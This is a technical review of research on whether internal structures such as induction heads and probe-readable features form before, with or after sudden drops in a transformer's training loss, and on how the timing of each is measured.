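# Loss transitions and probes: tracking when neural networks acquire internal structure

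## Background: training loss, attention heads and probes

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, in many small steps that tend to lower the loss, a measure of error. For most of a run, the loss usually falls slowly and smoothly. A loss transition is a short stretch of training in which the loss falls much faster than just before and just after, and a plateau is a long stretch in which it barely changes. Researchers who save copies of the weights during training (checkpoints) can also measure what has formed inside the network at each point, such as whether a component has taken on a recognisable job or whether some piece of information has become readable from the network's internal state. A structural measure is any number that tracks this kind of change.

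Some structural measures jump at about the same time as the loss. In the best-known case, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 language models through training and found that a component called the induction head forms early, just as the loss curve shows a bump. The timing alone doesn't show that the new structure lowered the loss. Testing that requires a loss curve and a structural curve from the same run, a rule for dating the change in each and, ultimately, changes to the training itself.

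### What the loss measures

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the loss for a batch of T tokens as the average of these terms:

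L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(correct token at position t)

Their running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. If the next word is "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is 2.53. Suppose a model suddenly learns something that raises the correct token's probability from 0.08 to 0.44, but only for 2 tokens in every 100. The loss on those tokens falls by 1.70, but the average loss falls by only 0.034, so a large, abrupt gain on a few tokens is easy to miss in the overall loss curve.

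A smooth loss curve is weak evidence that nothing abrupt happened during training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could acquire many skills, each suddenly, and still show a smooth total loss, because the skills matter for tokens of different frequency and are therefore learned at different times.

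Two training tasks come up throughout this literature. In next-token prediction, used to train models such as GPT, the model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and every position contributes to the loss. In masked-word prediction, used to train the BERT family, the model fills in gaps using the words on both sides. BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, then replaces 80% of those with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the loss is averaged over only the picked tokens. Masked-word and next-token loss values therefore aren't directly comparable, and comparisons between the two kinds of model have to use the timing and shape of the loss curves.

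### Layers, the residual stream and attention heads

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each standard layer has two parts: an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after ℓ layers the vector at a position is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far:

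h_ℓ = h₀ + Σₖ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k)

This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier layers added. After the last layer, a linear map converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

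An attention module consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it has access to, then turns the results into attention weights that add up to one. It averages the value vectors using those weights, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream at the position being updated. "The head attends to token X" means that the attention weight on X is large. In a next-token model, a head can attend only to the current position and earlier ones, while in BERT it can attend in both directions. The original BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all, and any of them might specialise.

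Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head's computation has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the value and output maps determine what the head copies from there and how it affects the prediction. A measure that captures one part can miss the other completely.

### The induction circuit

If token B follows token A in a text and A later appears again (A B … A), B is a good guess for the next token. For example, if an article mentions "Ada Lovelace" near the top and "Ada" again further down, "Lovelace" is a good guess for what follows the second "Ada". A transformer can make this guess using two attention heads in different layers.

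The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies information about the token there into the residual stream. The vector at B then encodes both that the current token is B and that the previous one was A.

The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the second A, its query encodes A. Its keys are computed from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at B encodes A and matches best. Elhage and colleagues attribute this match to the keys being shifted by one token. The induction head attends to B and copies B's identity into the residual stream at the second A, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

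This behaviour does not depend on what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving a model the same sequence of random tokens three times in a row, so knowing which words usually go together could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. Olsson and colleagues later defined induction heads by this behaviour. On repeated random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it raises that token's probability. The prefix-matching score measures the attention part. Real heads do this imperfectly, and Olsson and colleagues note that their measurements form a continuum, though a clear group of heads is far above chance.

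An ordinary one-layer model cannot build this circuit, because information about A must be in the residual stream at B before a head can use it in a key. In the first layer, the key at B depends only on B and its position. A single layer can match the second A with the first, but it then copies A instead of B. Elhage and colleagues show that one-layer models without MLPs amount to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus "skip-trigrams", rules such as "if *keep* occurred earlier and the current token is *in*, *mind* becomes more likely". Such a model can do some crude copying from context, but it cannot implement the general rule of predicting B when A recurs.

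*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if its size grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. Size here means the number of heads times the vector dimension times the bits of precision in the arithmetic. In the proof, Alice holds a string of k bits and Bob wants to know the bit at one position. They interleave Alice's bits with markers that Bob chooses, with a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros before the others, and end the sequence with another question mark. The correct induction output at the end is the bit Bob wants. The output of a single attention layer is a ratio of sums, and each sum splits into a part that Alice can compute and a part that Bob can compute, so Alice could send Bob her share in a message about as long as the transformer's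 size. Since no message shorter than k bits can always work, the transformer's size must be at least k, up to a constant factor. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which builds transformers by hand for set tasks, accordingly uses several layers for its induction head.

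The theorem is weak for models of ordinary size. A single layer with BERT's 12 heads and 768 dimensions, at 16-bit precision, has a size of 147,456 by this definition, far more than a text of 512 tokens requires. So the proof alone does not explain why one-layer language models lack induction heads. The evidence that they lack them is empirical. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task while two-layer ones could learn it.

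### Three kinds of structural measure

**Linear probes.** A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a frozen network's activations, the vectors it produces while processing an input, to predict some property such as a word's part of speech. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so high accuracy means the property is available in a simple form. The network's internal coordinates drift during training, so a probe fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another. A curve of probe performance over training is therefore best read as results from a series of separately fitted probes.

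A probe's high accuracy can also come from its own capacity to learn. A standard check, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is a control task, where researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scores 90% on parts of speech and 85% on random labels, its high score is very little evidence that the network represents parts of speech. A training run also provides another baseline, the checkpoint at step zero, before the network has learned anything.

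**Attention scores** require no fitting. They are computed by running the model on chosen inputs and measuring how much weight a head puts on the positions of interest. Examples include the prefix-matching score and, in work on BERT, the share of words for which attention picks out the grammatical parent. These scores show where a head attends, but not what it copies or whether later layers use it. Elhage and colleagues found that when heads have nothing to match, they often attend to a default token whose value vector is small, so a large weight moves almost no information. They suggest scaling each attention weight by the length of its value vector. Even then, an induction head's attention pattern doesn't show that its keys depend on a different head one layer down.

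Some measures are computed from the weight matrices alone, without any input text. Elhage and colleagues test whether a later head uses an earlier head's output by multiplying the relevant matrices and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. They had to correct a published diagram of these composition scores because a software bug had distorted it. To test whether a head copies tokens, they check whether the matrix from attended token to output has mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that tokens raise their own probability. By that test, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were copying. They call the eigenvalue test strong evidence rather than proof, since a matrix can pass it and still lower the probability of some tokens it should copy. A weight measure designed to detect one mechanism can also miss another with the same function. For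 example, Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head in models whose residual stream contains position information.

The local learning coefficient, usually written λ, is the main geometric measure of the loss around the current weights. The nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum form a region whose volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. For a plain bowl-shaped minimum in d dimensions, λ is d/2, and it is lower when the weights can move in some directions with almost no increase in loss. A change in λ indicates that the effective complexity of the solution has changed, but not what the network has learned. The measure is useful because researchers don't have to guess in advance which structure to look for. Barez and colleagues describe versions that isolate a single attention head, but these take a lot of compute to estimate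 and have so far worked only on toy models.

### Readable information and used information

None of these measures shows on its own that the structure affects the network's output, and probes give the weakest evidence. Activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They can also contain information that is only correlated with the property being probed, as when word frequency partly predicts part of speech. If probe accuracy rises well before the loss falls, the network may have built part of a useful mechanism, or the information may be a by-product unrelated to the later drop in loss.

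Finding out requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the direction w that the probe relies on from every activation h,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and see whether the network's performance suffers. If it does, the network was probably using the information, provided that the removal did not damage something else as well. If it does not, the matter stays open, because a second copy of the information may exist elsewhere. Activation patching works the other way round: researchers take the part of the activation that the probe picks out on one input, insert it while the network processes a different input, and check whether the output shifts accordingly.

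### How the two signals can be related

When a single run yields a loss curve and a structural curve, the structure may form before the loss changes. One would expect this of a mechanism with several parts, since a previous-token head does little for repeated text until an induction head exists to use it. The two may also change together, as far as the checkpoint spacing can show. The loss may change first, either because the network found some other way to improve or because the structural measure responds only once the structure is nearly complete. Finally, one may change without the other. A structure that helps on rare tokens can appear with no visible effect on the average loss, and the loss can fall for reasons unrelated to the structure.

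The answer can differ between measures on the same run, and between the overall loss and a narrower quantity such as the in-context learning score, which compares the loss late in a text with the loss early in it. The curves can also have different shapes. Barez and colleagues warn that a capability can appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it grows gradually. In that case, one can say whether the two coincide only after choosing which point on the gradual curve counts.

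That leaves three questions about each study: whether the loss transition and the structural change coincide, which begins first if they don't, and whether one causes the other. Their order alone can't establish cause, since a third development in the network could drive both curves, one with a longer delay. Test-time ablation, which removes a component from a finished checkpoint, can show that the network depends on the component at that point, but not that the component's formation lowered the loss. To test that, researchers have to intervene during training, by blocking the structure, speeding up its formation or changing the data that give rise to it, and see whether the loss transition moves too.

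## How to date the two signals and compare them

To show that a structure formed before the loss fell, researchers must date both changes. Each change takes many training steps, so researchers need a rule for picking a single step from its curve. When the changes are close together, the choice of rule can determine which one appears to come first.

### The break formula

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study of how BERT learns grammar, give a rule that others have since reused. For a curve f and a window of Δ steps,

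break(f, Δ) = argmax over t of [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The first bracket is the change over the next Δ steps, and the second is the change over the previous Δ. Their difference is large where a flat curve turns steeply upward, and the formula returns the step where this difference is largest. If no checkpoint lies exactly Δ steps away, Chen and colleagues estimate the missing value from the checkpoints they have.

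On a rising curve, such as a probe's accuracy, the formula gives the start of the rise, but on a falling loss it gives the point where the drop slows down. When a loss starts to plunge, the next change is more negative than the previous one, so the difference between them is negative. It turns positive only when the plunge slows. To date the start of a drop, one has to apply the formula to the negated loss, −f. Chen and colleagues describe the break as the "sharpest angle" in the curve, which could bend either way, but the printed formula finds only upward bends.

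The slip does not affect their two main dates, because both come from rising curves. One curve is the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the share of words whose grammatical parent the attention weights identify. The other is accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. They give the main loss drop in ordinary BERT as a range of steps, not a break date. They do report a break in a falling loss for a model penalised for attending to grammatical neighbours. They place this break at about 6,000 steps and treat it as the start of a transition, but they don't state whether they reversed the sign. If they used the formula as printed, the drop levelled off at about 6,000 steps rather than starting there.

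### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. A researcher saves a checkpoint every 5,000 steps and records a probe's accuracy and the loss at each one.

| Step | 10k | 15k | 20k | 25k | 30k | 35k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

With Δ = 5,000, the probe breaks at 20k. Its accuracy rises by 0.02 in the interval before 20k and by 0.23 in the interval after, so the formula gives 0.21, far more than at any other checkpoint. The loss falls by 0.6 between 20k and 25k, by 1.7 between 25k and 30k, and by 0.3 after that. With its sign reversed, the formula peaks at 25k with a value of 1.1. Without the reversal, it would peak at 30k, where the fall slows down, and the probe's apparent lead would double from 5k to 10k.

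Another common rule dates a curve to the point where it is halfway between its first and last values. With linear interpolation between checkpoints, the probe crosses its halfway value of 0.35 near 22.8k, and the loss crosses its halfway value of 4.6 near 26.8k. Other fractions and other windows are just as defensible.

| Rule | Probe | Loss | Apparent lead of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break, Δ = 5k, loss sign reversed | 20k | 25k | 5k |
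| Break, Δ = 5k, sign not reversed | 20k | 30k | 10k |
| Break, Δ = 10k, loss sign reversed | 20k | 20k | none |
| Halfway crossing | 22.8k | 26.8k | 3.9k |
| 10% of the total change | 20.2k | 20.7k | 0.5k |

The 5,000-step lead is one checkpoint interval, the smallest nonzero lead the break formula can return for this run. If both changes were abrupt, the probe jumped between steps 20,000 and 25,000 and the loss made its main drop between steps 25,000 and 30,000, so the true gap could be anywhere from a few steps to nearly 10,000. The loss also began to fall faster in the interval when the probe jumped, which is why the lead almost vanishes under the 10% rule.

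The formula returns a date for every curve, even a smooth one or pure noise. It also amplifies noise, because it combines three readings with weights 1, −2 and 1. If the readings have independent errors of size σ, the result has an error of √6·σ, or about 2.4σ. A break is meaningful only if the bend is well above that.

Interpolating between checkpoints cannot recover what happened between them. Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints less often later in training, and they warn that changes that look simultaneous in ordinary BERT may have happened one after another. Billa's *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) follows small transformers as they learn tasks such as addition and sorting. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps, every 500 up to step 50,000 and every 2,000 after that, so late events are dated much less precisely than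 early ones.

### Accuracy, log-probability and thresholds

The score on the vertical axis matters as much as the rule. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden gains in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gives each correct token a probability p and an answer has L tokens. If the tokens are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is

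accuracy ≈ p^L

For a five-token answer, as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The accuracy curve therefore looks like a late jump even though the model improves steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with multiplication and addition problems. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, and with more test questions even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which both give full marks or nothing. Their argument concerns models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints of one model.

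The date of a jump also depends on the threshold used for scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the pass rate on a pass-or-fail test as the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a cut-off τ. If the typical value of Z rises steadily, the pass rate changes fastest as that value crosses τ. Raising τ therefore delays the apparent jump even if the model is unchanged.

Cross-entropy loss is continuous, so this objection applies mainly to the measures researchers compare with it. Probe accuracy and UAS count each item as right or wrong and can register a gradual improvement late, which would hide a real lead over the loss. The bias reverses when researchers compare a continuous internal measure with task accuracy. Accuracy then changes late, so the internal measure can seem to lead even if both reflect the same steady improvement.

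In Billa's experiments, the log-probability of the correct answer reached the midpoint between its first and last values 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. For a given task, the average log-probability of the correct answer is essentially the loss with its sign reversed, because Billa's training loss covers only the answer tokens. Accuracy at the midpoint was typically between 0 and 15%, so Billa dates a capability to the first of at least three consecutive checkpoints with accuracy of 50% or more. That is a sensible way to date when a model can do a task, but it doesn't date the fall in the loss.

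This changes whether the internal measure leads. Billa tracks the effective number of dimensions in the model's activations, which dips early in training. For the hard tasks in the 85-million-parameter model, the dip never came before the log-probability had made a quarter of its total rise. It came before half of the rise in 22% of cases, before three quarters in 78%, and before nine tenths in all of them. So the dip usually comes before the model can do the task, but in most of these cases it comes after the loss has made half its improvement.

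Some of that early improvement probably has little to do with arithmetic. Billa's models predict one of 41 characters, so an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 41, or 3.71. A model that has learned only to answer with some digit has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. That is 38% lower, although the model cannot yet add. A loss that measures only the skill in question would allow a fairer comparison than either the full loss or the accuracy.

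Several studies have checked whether abrupt changes survive continuous scores. Chen and colleagues replaced UAS with the attention weight on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability p/(p + p̄), where p is the probability of the correct sentence and p̄ that of the incorrect one. Both curves still turned sharply. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They scored the models by accuracy, by the probability of the right option and by the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. By all three measures, performance began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports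 breaks at the same point in several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary. This agreement makes a scoring artefact less likely, although the statistics describe language rather than any particular component inside the network.

By contrast, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of thousands of models from a public leaderboard that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Pooling models with different designs and training data could easily hide abrupt changes within single runs, so this result is better evidence about scaling than about training. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps, and that it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism.

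### What a probe scores before training

A probe curve also needs a baseline, which is the probe's score on the untrained network. In Billa's smallest model, a probe for comparing two numbers scored 0.94 while the model got 49% of the answers right. Billa notes that such probes score highly even on random weights, because the probe can itself learn to map the input's structure to a few possible outputs. The answer format probably helps, since the model spells out LESS, EQUAL or GREATER one letter at a time and most of the letters follow from the one before. A score of 0.94 therefore doesn't show that training has produced anything, and only the rise above the baseline can count towards a lead.

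The probe and the model must also be scored the same way. Billa scores the probe on single tokens and the model on whole answers. On two-digit addition, the smallest model's probe got 75% of tokens right just before the model passed the 50% mark, while the model got 43% of answers right. If each of the three tokens in an answer independently had a 75% chance of being right, the whole answer would be right 42% of the time, so this gap could come entirely from the scoring. Scoring does not fully explain the gap for copying five tokens, where a probe accuracy of 81% would predict 35% of answers right, but the model got none.

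Sampling error adds to this. Billa splits 200 examples 80/20 to train and test each probe, which leaves about 40 for testing, so differences of a few percentage points between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise. The amount of training data, the regularisation and the test examples should stay the same across checkpoints. The random-label control described earlier should also be run at every checkpoint, because changes in the activations can make any labelling easier to learn.

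### Seeds and the time axis

Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and usually the order of the data, can pass through the same transition at different steps. With three seeds per model size, Billa found that the date at which a model acquired a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps. The lead of one signal over the other can vary less than the dates themselves. Suppose the probe breaks at 20k, 24k and 28k steps in three runs, and the loss breaks 2,000 steps later each time. Each signal's date varies by 8,000 steps across the runs, but the lead is the same in all three. If a researcher averages the curves across runs first, both averages change gradually and the two changes largely overlap. Researchers should therefore measure the lead in each run before averaging it.

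Averages can mislead even more when some runs learn a skill and others don't, because the average then describes a model that hardly ever occurs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that models trained with different seeds can fall into two groups, one that succeeds and one that fails, with few in between. The two groups remained when the study checked for a threshold effect by scoring each addition problem by the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously as the model improves.

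The choice of horizontal axis also matters, because a change might look sudden only because the optimiser was taking larger steps at the time. To check this, Chen and colleagues replotted their curves against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the length of their path, estimated from the saved checkpoints. The changes remained abrupt on all three axes. The learning-rate warm-up had also ended well before the changes.

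Two events keep their order on any axis that always increases during training, and a halfway crossing stays at the same moment in the run. But the size of a lead changes with the axis, and a break date can too, because windows of equal length on one axis are unequal on another. For example, a 5,000-step gap looks far larger on a logarithmic axis near the beginning of training than near the end. Du and colleagues plot performance against pretraining loss. This helps in comparing models of different sizes, but it cannot show whether anything leads the loss, because the loss replaces time on the axis.

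### Transitions that the average loss hides

All these rules assume that the loss curve shows the transition, but sudden gains on different tokens can average out to a smooth curve.

One remedy is to plot the loss for each token separately, which works if each token depends on one skill. If a token depends on several, its loss may fall a little as the model learns each one, and its curve blurs these improvements together. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) addresses both problems with POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), which splits the loss by example and by direction of movement through weight space.

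The method was tested on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers during 10,000 training steps.

1. **Choose directions.** Every 200 steps, they find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, using the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each new direction must be at right angles to the earlier ones. This gives 50 directions, and they drop any along which the average loss rose over training.

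2. **Divide up each change in loss.** Between two checkpoints with weights θₜ and θₜ₊₁, the share of example x's loss change that belongs to direction b is approximately

   ⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩ + ½ λₜ(x, b) · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩²

The first term multiplies the slope of the example's loss along b by the distance the weights moved along b. The second term corrects for the curvature λ. Computing λ for every example would take too much computation, so the method estimates it from the curvature for the whole dataset.

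3. **Add up the shares.** The running total for one example and one direction is its projected loss, a curve over training that includes only movement along b.

4. **Group similar curves.** For each direction separately, they discard the tokens whose projected loss rises, on average 2,361 of 5,000. They then cluster the rest with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups curves of similar shape and sets outliers aside.

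5. **Date the breaks.** They apply Chen and colleagues' formula with Δ = 100 to the curves in each cluster. If the average break comes after step 1,000, where the overall loss has flattened, they count the cluster as a hidden breakthrough.

Clustering the ordinary loss curves of single tokens separated the digit positions (ones, tens, hundreds and thousands) fairly well but did not isolate carrying. In the best cluster, 51.4% of the tokens involved a carry. With random digits, a carry reaches the tens place in 45% of sums and the hundreds place in 49.5%, so that cluster is little better than a random mix. In the best POLCA cluster, 97.3% of the tokens involved a carry, and the cluster captured about 74% of the carry tokens that the algorithm had not set aside. Kangaslahti and colleagues found hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of POLCA clusters and in none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves.

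The figure for carrying is less impressive than it looks because it is the best result from up to 50 directions, whereas the ordinary loss had only one clustering. Random directions did nearly as well, with a best cluster that was 90.2% carries. The choice of direction matters more for the late breaks, since random directions produced hidden breakthroughs in only 3.1% of clusters.

The sign problem also affects the count of hidden breakthroughs. Projected losses fall, but the printed formula doesn't reverse the sign, so a drop that started before step 1,000 and ended after it could count as hidden. The formula also assigns a date to curves with no sharp bend. The 35.5% figure is therefore better evidence that the methods differ than of how many transitions occurred.

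Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that a simple grammatical pattern could describe. One cluster consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, the projected loss for appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them) moved opposite to the loss for similar-looking phrases such as list items. Opposing movements like these partly cancel in an average, so the average loss can hide a change even when nothing else happens at the same time. The researchers labeled the clusters after forming them, partly by hand, and the grammatical patterns don't show that the model uses a separate mechanism for each group.

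A sharp fall in projected loss does not by itself mean that the model got better at those tokens, since movement along another direction may have raised their loss by as much. POLCA also does not measure attention heads or other structures, and it needs frequent checkpoints and computationally intensive curvature estimates, which has so far limited it to small models. It is useful here for finding which tokens to follow. If a structural measure jumps while the overall loss is flat, the loss on the tokens that the structure should help with may be falling at the same time. The structural change would then come well before the fall in average loss, but not before the fall in loss on those tokens.

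### What a claim of lead should report

A paper that claims a structure leads the loss should show both curves from the same run and give the exact rule used to date them, including the window and the sign. It should report the checkpoint spacing around each event, because a measured lead of one interval could mean a true lead of almost zero. It should also show the loss on the tokens that the structure should affect, next to the overall loss, and the result under at least one other rule and one other threshold. If it uses a probe, it should include the untrained and random-label scores. If it uses several seeds, it should list the lead for each run and state the time axis.

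The comparison also depends on when the researchers chose the measure. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all evidence of early internal signs is retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism, design a measure for it and then apply that measure to old checkpoints. If someone tries five unrelated measures, each as likely to move before the loss as after it, at least one will move before the loss in 97% of runs. Researchers could remove that advantage by fixing the measure and dating rule in advance, then testing them on new seeds. For the invented run above, one could report only that the probe broke one checkpoint before the loss with a 5,000-step window and at the same checkpoint with a 10,000-step window, so the order is unresolved until someone saves more checkpoints between 20k and 30k.

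## Observation: induction heads and the early bump in the loss

Much of the evidence that a structure and a loss transition arrive together comes from Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 models through one training run each. Most are small, with one to six layers, and some of these have no MLPs. Six are larger, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the loss curve with two scores, one for how much the model benefits from earlier text and one for what its attention heads do.

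### The two scores

To compute the in-context learning score, Olsson and colleagues ran every checkpoint on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and averaged the loss at each position. Written so that a higher number means more in-context learning, the score is

in-context learning score = (average loss at token 50) − (average loss at token 500)

They subtract in the opposite order, which only changes the sign. The score is in nats, the unit of any loss computed with natural logarithms. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, comparing geometric means (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). Olsson and colleagues call their choice of positions somewhat arbitrary. When they compared the last token of an 8,192-token text with various earlier ones instead, the score still varied little between large models.

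For the prefix-matching score, they string together four copies of the same 25 random tokens, with a start marker in front. The score is the average attention weight that a head puts on whatever followed the current token in the earlier copies, over ten such sequences. Three heads that they examined closely in the 13-billion-parameter model score 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94. (The printed definition, as amended in September 2022, names the token *before* the earlier occurrence. The sentence after it correctly names the token that induction would predict next.)

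A head can have a high prefix-matching score without being an induction head. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but score negatively on copying. They also used the weight matrices to check whether the matching relies on previous-token heads. In the small attention-only models, this measure agrees well with the prefix-matching score.

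The rule behind the score only partly describes real heads. In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with simple rules. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, attending to exact one-token matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and two-token matches added another 10%. The remaining quarter or so comes from something other than exact matching.

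### What changes between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens

In models with two or more layers, the in-context learning score is below 0.15 nats early in training. It climbs between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stays near 0.4 for the rest of the run. For the large models, this window covers perhaps 1–2% of training. Some heads' prefix-matching scores rise sharply in the same window.

The loss curve has a visible bump when induction heads form. Loss curves normally flatten as training goes on, and this is the only stretch where Olsson and colleagues saw the curve get steeper. The one-layer model has no bump, forms no induction heads and gains little in-context learning. The loss curves of the deeper small models first diverge from the one-layer model's curve at the bump.

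The models also begin to use longer stretches of text. Before the window, the loss largely stops improving after about the 50th token of a text. After the window, the loss keeps falling well past that token.

Olsson and colleagues chose the window from the slope of the in-context learning score, so that score was bound to rise inside it. They did not use the head scores or the loss bump to choose the window, so the evidence that all three changes happen together is that the head scores also change, and the bump also appears, inside it.

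The timing of the change also varies more than the headline figure suggests. In the small models, the change comes at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Their learning rate warmed up until 1.5 billion tokens, so the warm-up overlaps with the change, although the paper's main text says that the window matches no scheduled change in the training settings.

### Which predictions improve, and which get worse

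To find out how the predictions changed, Olsson and colleagues recorded the loss on one token from each of 10,000 texts at every checkpoint, which gave them a list of 10,000 numbers per checkpoint. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which such lists differ most. Each run traces a path when plotted along the top two directions, and the paths of all models with more than one layer turn sharply in the window. The turn means that a different mix of tokens was now improving, because faster training alone would have carried a path further between checkpoints without changing its direction.

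To see what the mix contained, they compared the start and end of the window on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel. Most of the differences were at repeated words. The last piece of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, became much easier to predict. The first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now predicted "Dursley" again.

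An induction head would make this mistake. A general improvement in language modelling would not explain why the loss on "Potter" rose, so the error is much more specific evidence of copying than the loss curves are. Olsson and colleagues present the passage as an anecdote, and it cannot show how much of the bump came from tokens like these.

### Whether the checkpoints can show an order

The large models have too few checkpoints to time these changes precisely. Olsson and colleagues saved 14 or 15 checkpoints per run, doubling the step number each time. At about 1.05 million tokens per step, the relevant checkpoints fall at 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside the window. (The two largest models switched to more tokens per step after 2.1 billion tokens, which spreads their later checkpoints even further apart.) Two events a billion tokens apart could easily look simultaneous.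 Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a coincidence is less surprising when a run has only 15 points in time.

The small models have 200 checkpoints each, about one every 50 million tokens. About 40 of these fall between 1 and 3 billion tokens, enough to detect a lead of a few hundred million tokens. But the paper does not report when each curve starts to change, and claims only that the changes share a window. Each model was also trained only once, so the data can't show how much a lead would vary with the random seed.

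All models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could have affected many of them at once, and the 34 models can't be counted as independent tests. Olsson and colleagues also trained another set of small models only on books, and the same change appeared. This makes it unlikely that one stretch of text caused the change, but the order of the data could still have affected when it happened.

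### Five stages in a two-layer model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed one such model closely enough to separate the stages. It has two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLPs and 3.4 million parameters, and it trained on about 5 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 10 training steps and used every tenth one for most of the analysis, so those checkpoints are about 10 million tokens apart.

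They divided the run into stages using the local learning coefficient λ, which is higher when the model's solution is more complex. To estimate it at a checkpoint w*, they let the weights wander nearby in small noisy steps that favour low loss, with a penalty that pulls them back towards w*. The estimate is the average rise in loss, scaled up:

λ̂ = nβ · [average loss of the wandering weights − loss at w*]

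Here n is the number of training examples, and β sets how strongly the wandering is biased towards low loss. Each direction where the loss rises with the square of the distance adds ½ to λ, each direction where it rises with the fourth power adds ¼, and a completely flat direction adds nothing.

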